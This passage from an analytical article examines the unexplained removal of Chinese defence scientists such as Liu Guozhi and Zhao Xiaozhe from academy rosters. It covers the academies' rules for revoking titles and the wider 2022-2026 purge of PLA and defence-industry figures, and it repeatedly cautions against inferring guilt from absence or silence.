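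- The academy urges a member to give it up if he or she has seriously violated scientific ethics, or behaved very improperly, and has badly damaged the reputation of the academicians as a group.
- The academy revokes it if that behaviour is especially serious, or if the member harms the national interest or breaks the law.
- A member may give it up voluntarily, a right the academy added in 2014.
- A member who takes foreign citizenship gives it up automatically.

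The Chinese Academy of Engineering adopted similar rules. These are the 2014 versions, and the academies may have changed the wording since.

An English summary, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Urges Academicians to Observe Laws, Ethics* (2016), is a little misleading about when a member's title can be revoked. It says this applies to members who "harm the national interest and break the law", as if both were necessary. In the Chinese text quoted by Sun, only a comma separates the two phrases, so either could be enough. The passage quoted in the summary also omits revocation for especially serious misconduct, under which a scientist who fabricated data on a large scale, for example, could lose the title without having committed a crime.

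Even if the academy confirmed that Liu no longer held the title, the reason would still be unknown. He could have given it up by choice or under pressure, or the academy could have revoked it on any of several grounds. He may also still hold the title, and the academy may only have hidden his profile.

### How Zhao's case differs

Zhao was born in Dalian in July 1963 and studied at what is now Dalian University of Technology from his first degree to his doctorate. The Chinese Academy of Engineering elected him in 2011, and he belonged to its divisions for information and electronic engineering and for engineering management. When his profile disappeared in August 2026, he was in much the same public position as Liu, with his name missing and no explanation given.

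On 29 October, about ten weeks after Caixin reported the missing profile, the Central Committee approved a report on Zhao's "serious violations of discipline and law" at its fifth plenary session and confirmed the Politburo's decision to expel him from the Party. The phrase is standard and doesn't reveal what he did, but it is an official finding against a named person. Liu's name had been missing for more than seven months by then.

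The same session confirmed the expulsion of Zhang Youxia, the PLA's top-ranking general until January 2026. His case shows in more detail how the Party reaches such a finding. According to Xinhua's *张又侠、刘振立严重违纪违法被开除党籍军籍* (2026), the CMC's discipline inspectors opened investigations of Zhang and Liu Zhenli, the former chief of the Joint Staff Department, with the approval of the Party leadership and the CMC. The CMC then sent its conclusions to the Politburo, which approved them on 21 September. The Politburo expelled both men from the Party, subject to confirmation by the Central Committee, and referred them to military prosecutors. The CMC had already expelled them from the armed forces.

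Xinhua also published the accusations, which included forming cliques, disloyalty to the Party, and taking very large sums from people the two men had helped get promoted. There is no comparable announcement about Liu Guozhi.

The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that nobody is investigating Liu Guozhi. The Central Committee had to vote on Zhao and Zhang because they were members, but Liu's membership ended in 2022. Such cases also become public through the national legislature. Caixin's *China Ousts Three Senior Defense Industry Figures From Legislature* (2026) reported the removal of Liu Cangli, a former head of nuclear weapons research, and two others, and counted 78 delegates dismissed since March 2023. But Liu Guozhi's term as a deputy ended in 2018. He no longer had a seat in either body, so neither needed to announce a decision about him.

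There would be the same silence if there were no case at all, so we can infer very little from it. It would be unfair to use the outcome of Zhao's case to predict Liu's.

### Other missing academicians

Liu's profile disappeared in the same week that Caixin reported four other defence scientists missing from academy rosters. *Three Top Defense Scientists Removed From China's Elite Engineering Academy* (2026) reported three missing names on 16 March, and *Chief Designer of China's J-20 Stealth Fighter Disappears From Elite Academic Roster* (2026) reported a fourth, from Liu's own academy, the next day.

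| Academician | Academy | Known for | Reported missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Manqing | Engineering | Radar and electronic information systems | March 2026 |
| Zhao Xiangeng | Engineering | Nuclear engineering | March 2026 |
| Wei Yiyin | Engineering | Missile guidance and aerospace technology | March 2026 |
| Yang Wei | Sciences | Chief designer of the J-20 fighter | March 2026 |
| Liu Guozhi | Sciences | High-power microwaves | March 2026 |
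| Zhao Xiaozhe | Engineering | Command-and-control systems | August 2026 |

Several of them held senior management posts as well as scientific ones. Wu had run a large state electronics company and was a vice-president of the engineering academy from 2022. Wei was deputy general manager of a state missile maker until June 2023. Zhao Xiangeng had been president of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, where Liu Cangli succeeded him in 2015.

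Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in the Asia Society newsletter *PLA Watch #18*, treat the March removals as an extension of earlier investigations of the Rocket Force and the big defence companies. They count at least nine academicians "stripped of their titles in recent years". They discuss the other four March cases but don't mention Liu, although they wrote two weeks after his profile was found missing.

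The timing makes a connection with the campaign plausible. Two academies removed the names of at least five defence scientists in about a week, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. That doesn't mean they are all accused of the same thing, and the academies have not published their reasons.

One defence-industry figure, Tan Ruisong, faced a full criminal case. Tan, a former chairman of the state aircraft maker AVIC, received a death sentence with a two-year reprieve on 25 March 2026. Morris and colleagues list the charges as bribery, embezzlement, insider trading involving more than 89 million US dollars, and disclosing confidential information. According to official statements, he used contracts and company restructurings in the defence sector for private gain.

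### The campaign in the PLA

The investigations have included many of the people who ran Chinese weapons procurement. Zhang Youxia was Liu's superior at the GAD, and Li Shangfu, a later head of its successor, lost his post as defence minister in 2023. Liu worked with or under such people for years, but so did many other officers, and serving in the same department is not evidence of wrongdoing.

The most careful public count is by Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, for CSIS, a research centre in Washington. It covers only generals and lieutenant generals, because there is too little public information on lower ranks. Between 2022 and February 2026 it found:

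- 36 officers officially purged, including those the Party had expelled and those the authorities had dismissed from their posts;
- 65 more who were missing or potentially purged, which the researchers inferred from their absence from important meetings they should have attended.

Nearly two-thirds of the total of 101 is based on absences. Absence is a fairly good but not reliable sign in this system. Lin and colleagues mention Wang Qiang, a former head of the Central Theater Command, who went missing, probably during an investigation, and then reappeared before someone else replaced him. They also think Dong Jun, the defence minister, came under investigation, yet he was still in office when they wrote.

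Their method would not work well for someone in Liu's position. He held one of the ranks they cover, but they finished the count three weeks before anyone reported his profile missing. A research fellow with no command or Central Committee seat also has few meetings where outsiders would expect to see him. Retirement does not rule out a case, since 11 of the 101 officers had already retired when theirs arose.

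Lin and colleagues trace much of the purge in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, to an investigation of corrupt procurement going back to the force's creation in 2015. All four of its past commanders have been officially purged. The researchers doubt that corruption explains the whole campaign. They also point to concerns about officers' loyalty and performance, factional struggles, and leaders who had built up their own followings. An official finding is therefore good evidence of the Party's decision about someone, but weaker evidence of its reasons.

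The campaign continued after their count. *Turning The Knife Inward* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, reports that the October plenum confirmed the expulsion of 33 people, 16 of them military figures, and calls this the most at any single plenum.
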